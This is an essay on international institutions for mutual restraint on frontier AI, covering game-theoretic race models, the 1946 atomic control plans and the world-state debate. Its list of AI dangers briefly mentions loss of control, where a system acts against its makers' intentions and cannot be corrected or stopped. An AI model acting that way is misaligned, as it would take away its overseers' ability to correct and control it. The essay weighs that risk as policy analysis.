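# New political institutions for mutual restraint on advanced AI and other powerful technology

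## Why rival states need an institution to hold back a technology together

Some technologies are so dangerous that rival states might all gain by holding back, but each fears that the others will not. Since the 1940s, scientists and political theorists have proposed international institutions that would set limits for several states at once, check that the states keep to them, and respond when one does not. An early and detailed plan, from 1946, was for atomic energy, and many recent ones are for artificial intelligence. The core of such a plan is a *mutual restriction*, a limit that each state accepts on condition that the others accept it too.

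### Frontier AI and its dangers

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies train these models with an automated process that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Training takes a huge number of arithmetic operations, each called a *FLOP*, and the total is a rough measure of a model's scale. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that. Because algorithms keep improving, a fixed threshold allows more capable models each year.

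The computation behind advanced AI runs on AI chips, specialised processors that frontier developers need by the thousand. Chips differ in power, so proposals often count them in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025. Chips are expensive physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, which makes them much easier to count than ideas, so they come up constantly in this field.

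*Superintelligence* is AI much more capable than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. It does not exist yet, though several companies are trying to build it. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower standard, met by AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks.

Four dangers lead people to propose restrictions. The first is loss of control, where nobody can correct or stop a system that acts against its makers' intentions. The second is misuse. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, worry about people using AI to design chemical weapons or write cyberweapons that work across borders. The third is war. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), argue that a nuclear-armed state might attack a rival's AI project to keep that rival from gaining a decisive military advantage, and they cite a war game in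 which the runners-up regularly fought. The fourth is concentrated power inside the winning country, where, they argue, the few people in charge of a superintelligence would find a coup much easier.

People disagree about how large these dangers are. Scher and colleagues think AI developers are not on track to solve the control problem in time. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, once AI can outperform humans at every task. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, finds the danger plausible but reports "intense disagreement between well-informed people". The size of the danger determines what kind of problem the states have.

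### Two states, two choices

A worried state would not achieve much by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. They estimate that a joint pause by the United States and China, with nobody enforcing it elsewhere, would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

So each state's best move depends on what the others do, which makes this a problem for game theory. The cleanest version comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, where Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled two countries that each choose a pace of development. A country can restrain itself, or it can proceed at full speed and neglect safety. (Restraint in their model means careful development. A ban would be a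 stricter form of the same choice.)

Here is their model with made-up round numbers. Reaching AGI first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. If both states choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but a state that restrains itself while the other proceeds has only one chance in four. If either state proceeds, each bears an expected loss of 1 from disaster. The first number in each cell is State 1's payoff and the second is State 2's.

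| Shared cost of 1 | State 2 restrains itself | State 2 proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 restrains itself** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **State 1 proceeds** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If State 2 restrains itself, State 1 gets a payoff of 6 by doing the same and 7 by proceeding with the technology. If State 2 proceeds, State 1 gets 3 by restraining itself and 5 by proceeding. Proceeding is better for State 1 in both cases, and State 2 has the same payoffs, so both proceed and get 5 each when they could have had 6. Talking doesn't solve this *prisoner's dilemma*, because a state that completely trusts its rival to restrain itself still does better by cheating.

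Now raise the shared cost from 1 to 3 and change nothing else.

| Shared cost of 3 | State 2 restrains itself | State 2 proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 restrains itself** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **State 1 proceeds** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

A state that expects restraint from its rival now prefers restraint too, 6 against 5. But a state that expects its rival to proceed still prefers to proceed, 3 against 1. Mutual restraint and mutual proceeding are therefore both stable, and suspicion alone can keep the states in the second, which is worse for both. This is an *assurance problem*, also called a trust dilemma or a stag hunt.

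Let A be the value of coming first, B the value of coming second, x the chance that a lone restrained state still comes first, and c the harm to each state if either proceeds. A state always gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by proceeding, which is 2 in the example. Proceeding adds the harm c only if the rival is restraining itself, because a rival that proceeds causes that harm anyway. So the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the gain exceeds c and an assurance problem when c exceeds the gain.

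By the same arithmetic, restraint is the better choice only if the chance that the rival also restrains itself is greater than the gain divided by c. That chance must exceed two-thirds when c is 3, but only one-fifth when c is 10.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978), the classic statement of the problem, argues that the fear of being exploited does the most to drive rivalries between states. No authority makes and enforces law among states, so a state that cooperates alone may face ruin. Even a state that trusts its rival today has to worry about the future, because leaders cannot bind their successors. Governments may also overlook restraint as an option. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway towards the Persian-Afghan border before Russia did. It ranked the outcomes in which Britain built, Russia built, or both built, but left out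 the one in which neither did.

### Which game the AI race is

The most common view is that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a treaty would be unstable because *breakout* is too easy: a state could rush to build the forbidden capability, openly or in secret, before the others could respond. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes the case formally by defining a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so any state that slows down for safety loses ground. But that formula has no term for catastrophe. A state that ignores this risk will race, so the main question is whether states take it into account.

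*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, models the choice between building superintelligence and holding back. Suppose that nothing happens if neither side builds it. A side that builds alone has probability p of losing control. It wins W if it keeps control and loses D if it doesn't. Building alone then beats mutual restraint only if (1 − p)W is greater than pD, so the game becomes an assurance problem once p exceeds W/(W + D). That cut-off is 50 percent if disaster is as bad as victory is good, and 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad. Some heads of AI companies have publicly accepted the 10 percent figure.

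That is a good argument that mutual restraint would be stable once reached, but it does not show that states would reach it. Katzke and Futerman, who also think that the race is a trust dilemma, illustrate the difficulty. In their example, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control, and that refraining carries a 20 percent chance that China builds it, which the United States considers as bad as losing control. A state that cares only about its own survival will build superintelligence in that position, unless someone shows it that the chance of its rival doing so is really below 10 percent.

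Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for both kinds of game and more. In their model a racing state runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, and what matters is how bad the catastrophe would be relative to the value of a safe win. Take two evenly matched states, a winner-takes-all prize and little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. Putting those values into their formulas gives the following:

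- Below about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states have an assurance problem.
- Above about 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does.

If the loser keeps 30 percent of the prize, the lower boundary falls to about 0.8. When the states are unevenly matched, the leader can also be frightened enough to pause while the laggard sees its chance and races. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding states would leave less room for a pause.

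Advocates of mutual restraint tend to overlook the possibility that states that see little danger may not want it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a game in which two players earn 2 each per round if both race and 1 each if both play safe. Game theorists call this Deadlock. The players benefit from agreeing to play safe only if the risk that builds up over the whole race can exceed about 13 percent.

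The standard way out of a prisoner's dilemma is to play it repeatedly, so that a player who cheats in one round can expect punishment in the next. This works less well for AGI because, as Abraham and colleagues point out, its arrival ends the game, and there may be no later round in which to punish a cheat. In their repeated version, cooperation is easier to sustain while AGI seems unlikely to arrive in the next round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. That suggests restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, at least while the expected gains still look larger than the danger.

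These models are not very realistic. Long before the AI debate, Wagner argued in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) that both games are usually inadequate models of how states cooperate, and he called for better models of how agreements are enforced without a world government. The models do show that the dispute depends on a few beliefs about the danger, the prize and the rival. Those beliefs differ between governments and can change with an election, so a sensible designer would want an institution that works in either game.

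### The four tasks of an institution

Ho and colleagues list four regulatory functions that an international body could perform for AI: setting standards, helping states implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. None of these is exactly a penalty for breaking the rules, although withholding chips could serve as one. With penalties added, the functions can be grouped into four tasks, each of which changes something in the tables above.

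*Making rules* defines what counts as proceeding with the technology. Without an agreed line, such as a compute threshold, one state's routine research looks to another like a breakout. *Carrying out* the rules turns a government's promise into limits on the companies and laboratories that do the work. In *auditing*, or verification, other states or a shared body check that a state is keeping to the restriction, which gives each side grounds for confidence in the other. *Enforcement* is the action others take against a state, company or person found breaking the restriction, and it makes cheating less worthwhile.

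The right mix of auditing and penalties depends on the game the states are in. In an assurance problem, auditing matters most. According to the LessWrong post, a treaty would not strictly need enforcement once each side was sure the other would comply. In a prisoner's dilemma, auditing alone would fail because a state gains by cheating even when it knows its rival is complying. The penalty has to be large enough, and detection likely enough, to cancel that gain. Auditing AI is also hard. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists the reasons, including that people can copy weights and run training in secret.

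Someone has to hold these powers, and whoever does becomes a danger too. A single body that performed all four tasks could set the compute threshold just above a favoured member's largest model, send its inspectors mostly to that member's rival, decide for itself what ambiguous computer logs meant, and cut off the rival's chips. Nielsen argues more generally that surveillance gives the watchers power over the watched, and he calls reliance on a trusted authority "a single point of failure".

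The traditional remedy is *separation of powers*, which gives rule-making, execution and judgment to different bodies that can check one another. In a national government these are the legislature, the executive and the courts. An AI institution might have a council that votes on the limits, an agency that puts them into practice, inspectors who report facts but have no say over punishment, and a tribunal that decides whether those facts amount to a violation. The tribunal would not impose the sanctions itself. Rival states won't join without this separation, because a government that suspects its rival of controlling the whole institution has no reason to let the inspectors in.

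### Treaty, organisation and supranational authority

States can set up such an institution in several legal forms, which differ mainly in what can happen to a member without its consent. Suppose some states have agreed on a compute threshold, and most now want to lower it tenfold, but one refuses.

If rival states have only a treaty, a state that refuses a new limit keeps the old one. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) bases treaty law on free consent and the duty to keep one's promises. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent. A country that never signs could train any AI system it liked, and the members would have to use other means of pressure, such as sanctions or control over chips.

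An international organisation adds a permanent body with staff, meetings and votes. E-International Relations, an academic publisher, describes it as a body made up only of states, usually founded on a treaty, and governed and funded by its members. It can collect reports and send inspectors wherever its members have agreed to let them in. But it can usually only make recommendations on the new threshold, and the state that refuses may ignore them. One exception is the United Nations Security Council, whose decisions UN members agree in advance to carry out, though any of its five permanent members can veto them.

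Under a supranational authority, a majority can bind a state that refuses. According to a University of Portsmouth text, states in such an arrangement give up their veto and accept majority decisions, even ones they oppose, but they must first agree to pool their sovereignty.

Supranational institutions are rare. The European Union is the only clear example of a major one, according to E-International Relations, and it is only partly supranational. Carleton University describes the EU as supranational in economic matters but intergovernmental in military and foreign policy, where member states kept control. A binding limit on frontier AI would involve both areas.

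## The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy

In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United Nations General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways to keep atomic energy peaceful. Only the United States had atomic bombs, and American officials expected the Commission to look to them for a plan. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee to prepare one. The committee gave the work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency. One of them, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, he did the most to shape the plan.

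In March 1946, Barnard, Oppenheimer and their fellow consultants finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. It proposed an *international monopoly*, in which only one jointly controlled body may develop the dangerous form of a technology. Some recent proposals for AI borrow this idea.

### The case against inspection alone

Barnard and colleagues first considered a treaty in which states would promise not to build bombs and let inspectors check. They gave it up mainly because peaceful and military atomic programmes share most of their steps. Both begin with uranium, and both can produce plutonium or uranium-235, the materials that explode in a bomb. An inspector at a legal plant would have to judge what its operators intended to do with the product, and the operators could change their minds after the inspector left.

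Inspection posed serious practical problems. A single plant for separating uranium-235 would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters and keep track of where scientists worked. They would need to know as much as the operators, because they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. The consultants doubted that good engineers would want a job looking for bad faith, and expected it to attract the sort of men who had joined the squads that enforced Prohibition.

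They put more weight on a political argument. If rival states could all run dangerous plants, each would wonder what the others were doing with theirs, and that suspicion would be a reason to start a secret programme.

So the consultants proposed to take the dangerous activities away from states altogether and give them to an international Atomic Development Authority. The plan still included inspection, but made it much easier. Any uranium mine that the Authority did not run would be a violation, so inspectors would not need to determine what the uranium was for.

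The plan depended on the fact that uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium becomes useful only once someone has a fair amount of uranium, so whoever controlled the uranium controlled every later step. The consultants admitted that a state might still cheat, but they thought the whole chain of work from mine to bomb was too large to hide. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, was less confident. The Department of State's *Notes of a Meeting Between the United States Delegation* (1946) covers a conference with military officers in August 1946, where Groves thought it would not be difficult to hide any of the uranium-separation processes inside one of America's larger industrial plants.

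### What the Authority would own and what states would keep

The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and turning this material into a weapon. They divided the field as follows.

| For the Authority alone | Open to states and companies, mostly under licence |
|---|---|
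| Mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Using radioactive tracers in medicine and research |
| Separating uranium-235 | Running small research reactors |
| Running reactors that make plutonium | Making radioactive materials in small reactors |
| Research on atomic explosives | Running power reactors on "denatured" fuel |

Denatured fuel contained an added substance that had to be removed before the fuel could be used in a bomb. The consultants estimated that a state diverting the fuel from one power reactor would need two or three years to make a few bombs. The Authority would own this fuel and lease it out, and the lease would give the Authority's staff the right to enter the plant.

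Denaturing was the shakiest part of the scheme. The Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) announced in April that Groves had convened scientists from the bomb project to review it in response to public questions. By June the American negotiator was telling the United Nations that the public had overestimated it.

Although the plan aimed to get rid of atomic explosives, the Authority would do its own research on them. The consultants reasoned that the line between safe and dangerous work would move as knowledge grew, and that only the best-informed body in the field could tell where it was. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might then ask the state to open the site.

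The Authority would have no army to protect its plants. The consultants thought that a United Nations guard could offer little more than token resistance to the country where a plant stood. They therefore proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among several countries, so that if one state seized those on its territory, others could take over similar ones on theirs. They were much vaguer about who would control the Authority itself, suggesting that the Security Council might oversee it, much as congressional committees oversee American agencies, and leaving the details to later negotiation.

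### The stages of the handover

The United States would give up its monopoly in steps, starting with knowledge. During the negotiations it would disclose mainly theory, which Acheson's committee estimated might save a capable country up to a year of a five-year bomb programme. Once a treaty had created the Authority, the United States would give it most of the remaining science. Industrial know-how would follow when the Authority was ready to run production plants, and the design of the bomb would come last. Physical control would also pass in stages, from mines to production plants to explosives.

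The consultants left the dates to negotiation and did not say when the United States should stop making bombs. They pointed out that the existing plants would stay on American soil throughout the transition, so a collapse of the plan would leave the United States ahead. This was meant to reassure Americans, but a Soviet reader could take it as a warning.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier and veteran adviser to presidents, to present an American plan to the Commission. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech of 14 June 1946, kept the Authority, its monopoly on dangerous work, the licences and the stages, and added punishment for violations.

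Barnard and colleagues had relied on early warning to give other states time to act "alone or in concert". Baruch wanted the treaty to set penalties in advance for illegally possessing or using a bomb, illegally possessing or separating bomb material, seizing the Authority's property, interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. He also wanted to prevent permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing these penalties. He argued there would be no time for debate, because a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months.

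Baruch also proposed that the United States stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after a control system was working and the punishments were in place. This was a harder line than the March report, which had left the date open. Baruch did offer some information during the talks and more at each stage, although the historian Craig writes in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* that he refused to hand over any material or information until inspection was complete.

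The private American position was tougher than the public one. At the August meeting, Admiral Turner noted that the United States had not definitely committed to destroying its bombs, whatever the public believed, because Baruch had said only that it would dispose of them under the treaty. General Kenney wanted the country to keep a stockpile in trust for a United Nations force. He also suggested that the United Nations' Military Staff Committee decide when each stage was complete, and he saw it as an advantage that this would keep the veto. Ferdinand Eberstadt, one of Baruch's team, thought this was a very good suggestion. Some of the people who opposed a veto over punishment therefore supported one over the timetable for giving up American bombs.

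### The Soviet counter-proposal

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days after Baruch's speech. His *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) proposed a ban on making or using atomic weapons. States would destroy their existing stocks within three months of ratification, according to *Disarmament Negotiations*, a chronology that American officials later prepared for their president. The Soviet plan therefore reversed the American order by putting the ban and the destruction of the bombs before the system of control.

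Enforcement under the Soviet proposal was weak. *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, records that Gromyko at first wanted each state to punish violators within its own borders. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied by listing earlier bans on weapons and methods of war that had failed, going back to the ban on poisoning wells. By the end of July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko was saying that the Security Council could also impose sanctions. But he kept the veto, so the Soviet Union or the United States could have blocked any sanction against itself. He thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

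### The December 1946 vote

The records show that the Atomic Energy Commission voted twice on the American plan. Craig instead describes a final vote in the Security Council in late 1946, in which the Soviet Union abstained.

On 20 December the Commission approved the plan in principle by ten votes to none. Poland abstained and Gromyko had withdrawn from the discussion, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Atomic Control Approved by U.N. Commission; Churchill Hits Burma Freedom* (1946). On 30 December it adopted its full report, again with ten votes in favour, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) cabled that result home the same day, and a New York Herald Tribune report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* also gives the vote as ten to none.

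The Security Council cannot have settled the matter in December 1946. The Commission's chairman sent it the report on 31 December, and the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) shows members still debating it on 14 February. The two bodies are easy to confuse because the Commission consisted of the states on the Council plus Canada, according to *Atomic Energy Commission*, a summary from Cambridge University Press.

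The Commission could only recommend, so the Soviet Union could abstain there and still use its veto in the Security Council. Before the vote on 30 December, Gromyko objected that the report did not place the control system specifically under the Security Council and that its proposals on the veto amounted to a revision of the United Nations Charter. He also argued that a ban on atomic weapons should come first.

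The talks dragged on until 1948, when the United States proposed suspending the Commission's work. The UN Security Council's *Resolution of 22 June 1948* (1948) passed the Commission's three reports to the General Assembly. In September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had set off an atomic explosion.

### Why the plan failed

One explanation is that each government was asking the other to restrain itself first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its uranium and its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Groves thought the stages would take at least five years. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its arsenal within three months with little more than a promise in return.

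At a meeting in August, Eberstadt suggested a possible compromise in which the United States might hold the bombs in trust, then pass them to a United Nations force, which might finally destroy them. But John Hancock, another of Baruch's team, said the delegation did not intend to compromise on the plan's basic principles. The military planners had estimated in January that a great power starting from scratch would need five to seven years to produce atomic explosives with foreign industrial help, and fifteen to twenty without it. The Soviet Union took less than four years, so Groves's five-year handover would have lasted longer than the American monopoly it was meant to protect.

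Craig gives more weight to distrust. In February 1946 a radio reporter revealed that Soviet spies had penetrated the atomic project. Craig argues that Truman and his advisers then could not accept handing the bomb to an international agency while the Soviet Union might be secretly building its own. According to Craig, even a "99% guarantee" that the other side was not cheating was not good enough for the American Joint Chiefs of Staff.

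The wording in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Guidance as to the Military Implications of a United Nations Commission* is slightly different: "ninety-nine percent effectiveness is no guarantee". The paper dates from January 1946, before either American plan existed and before the spy story broke. Its judgment concerned inspection in general among fully sovereign states. The chiefs concluded that effective sanctions were as vital as inspection and that the veto stood in their way, a position Baruch later took as well. They thought the ultimate solution was a world state, but that it was out of reach for the time being. They still wanted the government to keep looking for a workable system, because they saw an arms race as the certain alternative. They also wrote that the United States should not destroy its bombs.

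Whether 99 percent is enough depends on how bad the other 1 percent would be. Suppose joining a treaty leaves a 1 percent chance that a rival secretly builds bombs while everyone else has disarmed. Joining is then worse than an open arms race only if the harm of being caught unarmed would be more than 99 times the benefit of avoiding the race. The chiefs expected that a few bombs could kill millions of people, so they may well have thought the harm was that large. But they did not make the comparison, and their remark alone does not show that control was hopeless.

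The question of who would run the Authority seems harder to me than the order of the steps, because no reordering of the steps would have resolved it.

 

Craig argues that in 1946 only the United States could have supplied the inspectors and the armed forces needed to invade a violator, so Stalin saw the plan as a cover for American supremacy. Barnard and colleagues wanted an international staff, but most of the people who knew how to run atomic plants were American. The Joint Chiefs also doubted that any great power would trust reports from foreign inspectors. Ten of the Commission's twelve members had just voted for the American plan, so without a veto the Soviet Union could expect to lose a vote on whether to punish it.

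Craig claims that neither government wanted an agreement. In his account, Stalin would never have accepted one, and Truman used Baruch's plan to avoid the blame. Some evidence from both sides supports this. According to the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or desirable. A Department of Energy history recounts that Secretary of State James Byrnes planned in October 1945 to urge Truman to procrastinate. Groves told the August meeting that the talks should make the American plan look fair and patient, so that the world and American scientists would support whatever the United States did if the Soviets refused.

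But the officials at that meeting also argued at length about who would certify each stage and what would happen to the bombs, which they would have had little reason to do if they had only wanted a pretext. The evidence that they had low expectations is stronger than the evidence that they acted in bad faith. Craig also goes too far when he says that accepting Baruch's plan would have exposed the Soviet Union to punishment for its existing bomb project. Baruch's penalties were for violating a treaty in force, and a state that declared its project and handed it over would not have violated one. Stalin would still have had to believe that the other members would agree.

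## World government or a union of states that check one another

In the first years after Hiroshima, the Joint Chiefs thought a world state was the ultimate solution, and almost everyone who believed the bomb required a new world order wanted one, according to Deudney's *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (2024). These advocates also knew that a world state might become a despotism. They devised many checks and balances, but none looked strong enough to rely on.

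Support has shrunk since then. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, practically no one in the academic debates favours a coercive, centralised world government. A few theorists still argue that nothing weaker could restrain a state with nuclear weapons. Daniel Deudney, an American political theorist, thinks such a state could be restrained by a *union of mutual restraint*, in which states have no single ruler and bind one another through shared institutions with divided powers.

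### The case for a world state

Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, builds on the sociologist Max Weber and gives a state four characteristics:

- It has a monopoly of force, so the people who control organised violence act as one team and cannot decide on its use separately.
- It is legitimate, meaning that those who live under its power accept that power as right.
- It is sovereign, with the exclusive right to enforce the law.
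- It is a corporate actor, whose members can act together as a single agent.

A world state would have these characteristics for the whole planet, but it could still be quite loose. Wendt (2015), in *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, would let countries keep their own armies, cultures and local politics, as long as a common procedure made binding decisions about force. He compares those armies to the National Guards of the American states and suggests that no country should use force without United Nations authorisation.

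Craig borrows Wendt's definition but concentrates on nuclear weapons. His world state would take every nuclear weapon from existing states and stop anyone from building more. He argues that nobody can disinvent these weapons, and that a nuclear war will come eventually while several states hold them and no authority can prevent their use. A world body with laws and courts could not safely enforce them against states that kept their bombs. If Russia invaded the Baltic states, to take Craig's example, the body would have to let it happen or go to war with a nuclear power. A few missiles are also easy to hide and enough to decide a war, so no state would disarm unless it was sure that all the others had.

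By that standard, Wendt's looser version may not be enough. A national army that needs permission to fight could still fight without it, and if it had nuclear weapons, nobody could safely stop it. Wendt thinks the key problem for anything short of a world state is "unauthorized violence by rogue Great Powers". His decentralised design has the same problem unless the nuclear weapons are under common control.

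The case for a world state is weakest on how it would get the weapons. Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of power politics, had decided by 1960 that a world state was necessary. But he saw that neither superpower would accept a government stronger than itself while the two were competing, so they would have to settle their political conflict first. James Burnham, an American political writer, wanted the United States to use its early monopoly on the bomb to destroy the Soviet Union and then form a world government. According to Craig's *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), the philosopher Bertrand Russell also once argued for war on the Soviet Union for this purpose. Morgenthau found conquest and surrender equally unacceptable and settled for coping without a solution. Craig hopes that the nuclear powers will compromise once they see that the present system threatens them all,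 but he doesn't explain how they would reach a compromise.

### Deudney's alternative to anarchy and hierarchy

In *Bounding Power* (2007), Deudney starts from the fact that people need protection from organised violence by both foreign armies and their own government. The danger from foreign armies is severe under anarchy, where no authority stands above the states, while the danger from government is severe under hierarchy, where order comes from subordination to a ruler.

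Deudney calls a third kind of order *negarchy*. Inoguchi (2008), in a review of *Bounding Power*, explains it as order that comes from mutual restraints. It is the central idea of what Deudney calls republican security theory, which holds that people are secure only when something restrains violence. Sometimes a mountain range or the lack of advanced weapons is enough restraint. Otherwise people have to build restraints through institutions.

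How large an area needs common institutions depends on how destructive weapons are. In Deudney's history, states grew as weapons became more destructive, until states the size of France or Germany could not withstand the Second World War and two continental superpowers became dominant. Nuclear missiles then made even the superpowers too small to protect their people. Deudney compares the older states to billiard balls, which could survive a collision, and nuclear-age states to eggs. He thinks the eggs need a carton, meaning institutions that keep states from colliding, rather than a single larger state.

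The book's boldest claim is that a world authority could do without the usual means of repression. States keep large armies mainly because other states threaten them, and a ruler can turn an army on the population. With no foreign states to defend against, a world authority would need no foreign policy or conventional army, so its founders could design it without the forces that tyrants use.

This works only if every major power joins. If Russia or China stayed out, the authority would have outside enemies. It would also have to deal with members who secretly rearmed, and Craig doubts it could do so without acquiring substantial state powers. A world state would have no neighbours either, so the claim does not by itself favour Deudney's union. The two designs differ mainly in what happens when a member disobeys.

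### A union without an enforcer

Deudney's 2024 chapter describes a nuclear union with a constitution. No state or international body could have nuclear weapons ready for use. The union would have no general enforcer, and members would have an explicit right to leave.

The plan centres on controlling plutonium and enriched uranium. Deudney estimates that the world's stock would roughly fill a high-school basketball gymnasium. States would fully inventory this stock, stop producing plutonium, enrich less uranium and dismantle all their deployed weapons. They would keep the means to rebuild some weapons, which strategists call a *virtual arsenal*, at isolated, hardened sites with anti-aircraft and missile defences. These sites would be alike in all member states, and the members would monitor one another's.

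Suppose rebuilding a weapon takes two months. If one state starts, the others notice and start too, and two months later they are all deterring one another again. The first state has gained nothing, so the others have removed its reason to cheat without needing a world army to overpower it. This is the best answer to Craig's claim that only a monopoly of weapons can control a nuclear power.

But suppose the state had secretly kept ten finished bombs. It would be the only nuclear power for two months, and an attack would destroy the cities even if the hardened sites survived. So the design depends heavily on an accurate inventory of bomb material, and even a small error could matter a great deal.

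Deudney adds several other restraints. States would publish the results of weapons tests or, better, test only together. They would open their weapons laboratories to one another, an idea the physicist Niels Bohr proposed early in the nuclear age. More than one authority would have to agree before a state could use a nuclear weapon, and the members would write this rule into their constitutions in parallel. Leaders who broke the rules would lose part of their legal immunity and could face trial in courts with universal jurisdiction. It is not clear who would arrest a president whose own police refused to, since the union is supposed to have no general enforcer.

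Deudney also wants schools to teach what nuclear weapons do, and leaders to swear oaths to the union. He even suggests that the members might occasionally explode a bomb in some remote place while the responsible officials sit as close as is minimally safe. The idea is strange, but he is right to worry that people forget about weapons they never see.

### Tyranny or American dominance

Deudney objects to a world state mainly because nobody could escape from it if it became tyrannical. People can sometimes flee a national tyranny, and other states can sometimes defeat it, but a world tyranny would have no border to cross and no rival, and it would hold all the nuclear weapons. Governments are supposed to protect people from violence, so Deudney thinks it makes little sense to replace the danger of war with a government that could kill its citizens with impunity.

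Craig takes this danger seriously, but he insists that somebody must be able to prevent the use of nuclear weapons and that only a world state can. He would rather accept this and look for ways to prevent tyranny than support a union he thinks cannot work. He proposes no safeguards himself.

Wendt is more hopeful on this point. He argues that a world empire that denied its subjects equal standing would be unstable, because they would eventually try to break away. Yet he admits that unequal political orders have lasted for long periods, and rebels against a world state with every nuclear weapon would be less likely to succeed than most rebels.

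Craig then argues that Deudney's union would amount to a *Pax Americana*, a peace under American rule. A body able to disarm the great powers would need enormous resources and political influence, and Craig thinks only the United States could supply them. He also cites a 2012 paper in which Deudney and John Ikenberry, a scholar of international order, hoped for the "worldwide triumph of the liberal vision". Russia and China would therefore see the union much as Stalin saw the 1946 plan and would refuse to join. The remaining members would need to stay armed against them under central command, which Craig says would basically be the world we already have.

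He considers two possible responses for Deudney. The union's supporters could wait for Russia and China to become liberal, but that may never happen, and waiting is an odd way to deal with a danger they call urgent. Or the United States could seek enough nuclear superiority to force its rivals to join. That would risk the war the union was meant to prevent, and if it succeeded, the result would be an American world state.

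Craig asks whether the United States would disarm under a body that Russian and Chinese officials dominated. It surely would not. But the problem is even worse for his own proposal, because a world state would take all the American weapons and keep them. Each great power would have to trust whoever ran it far more. Craig knows that states would reject a world state dominated by one of them, so he proposes compromise. If compromise could give all the weapons to one body, it is hard to see why it could not create a union in which nobody has any.

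Craig also moves too quickly from Deudney's liberal sympathies to the conclusion that the union must be American-led. Governments that detest each other's politics could still inspect each other's hardened sites. American power also looks less overwhelming than it did when Craig wrote. *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) describes the United States as facing two near-peer adversaries. That makes American control of a union less likely, although it may also mean no country is strong enough to start one.

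*The nuclear condition in the twenty-first century* (Beardsworth, Behr and Luke, 2019) introduced a journal issue in which Deudney and Craig set out their opposing designs. In his article, as Lewis-Jones reports it, Deudney argues that all states want to survive, whatever their ideology, and are therefore far more likely to agree to verified cuts on all sides than to create a central body and give it decisive military power. That is a good argument against the world state, but it doesn't settle who would have the most influence in the union.

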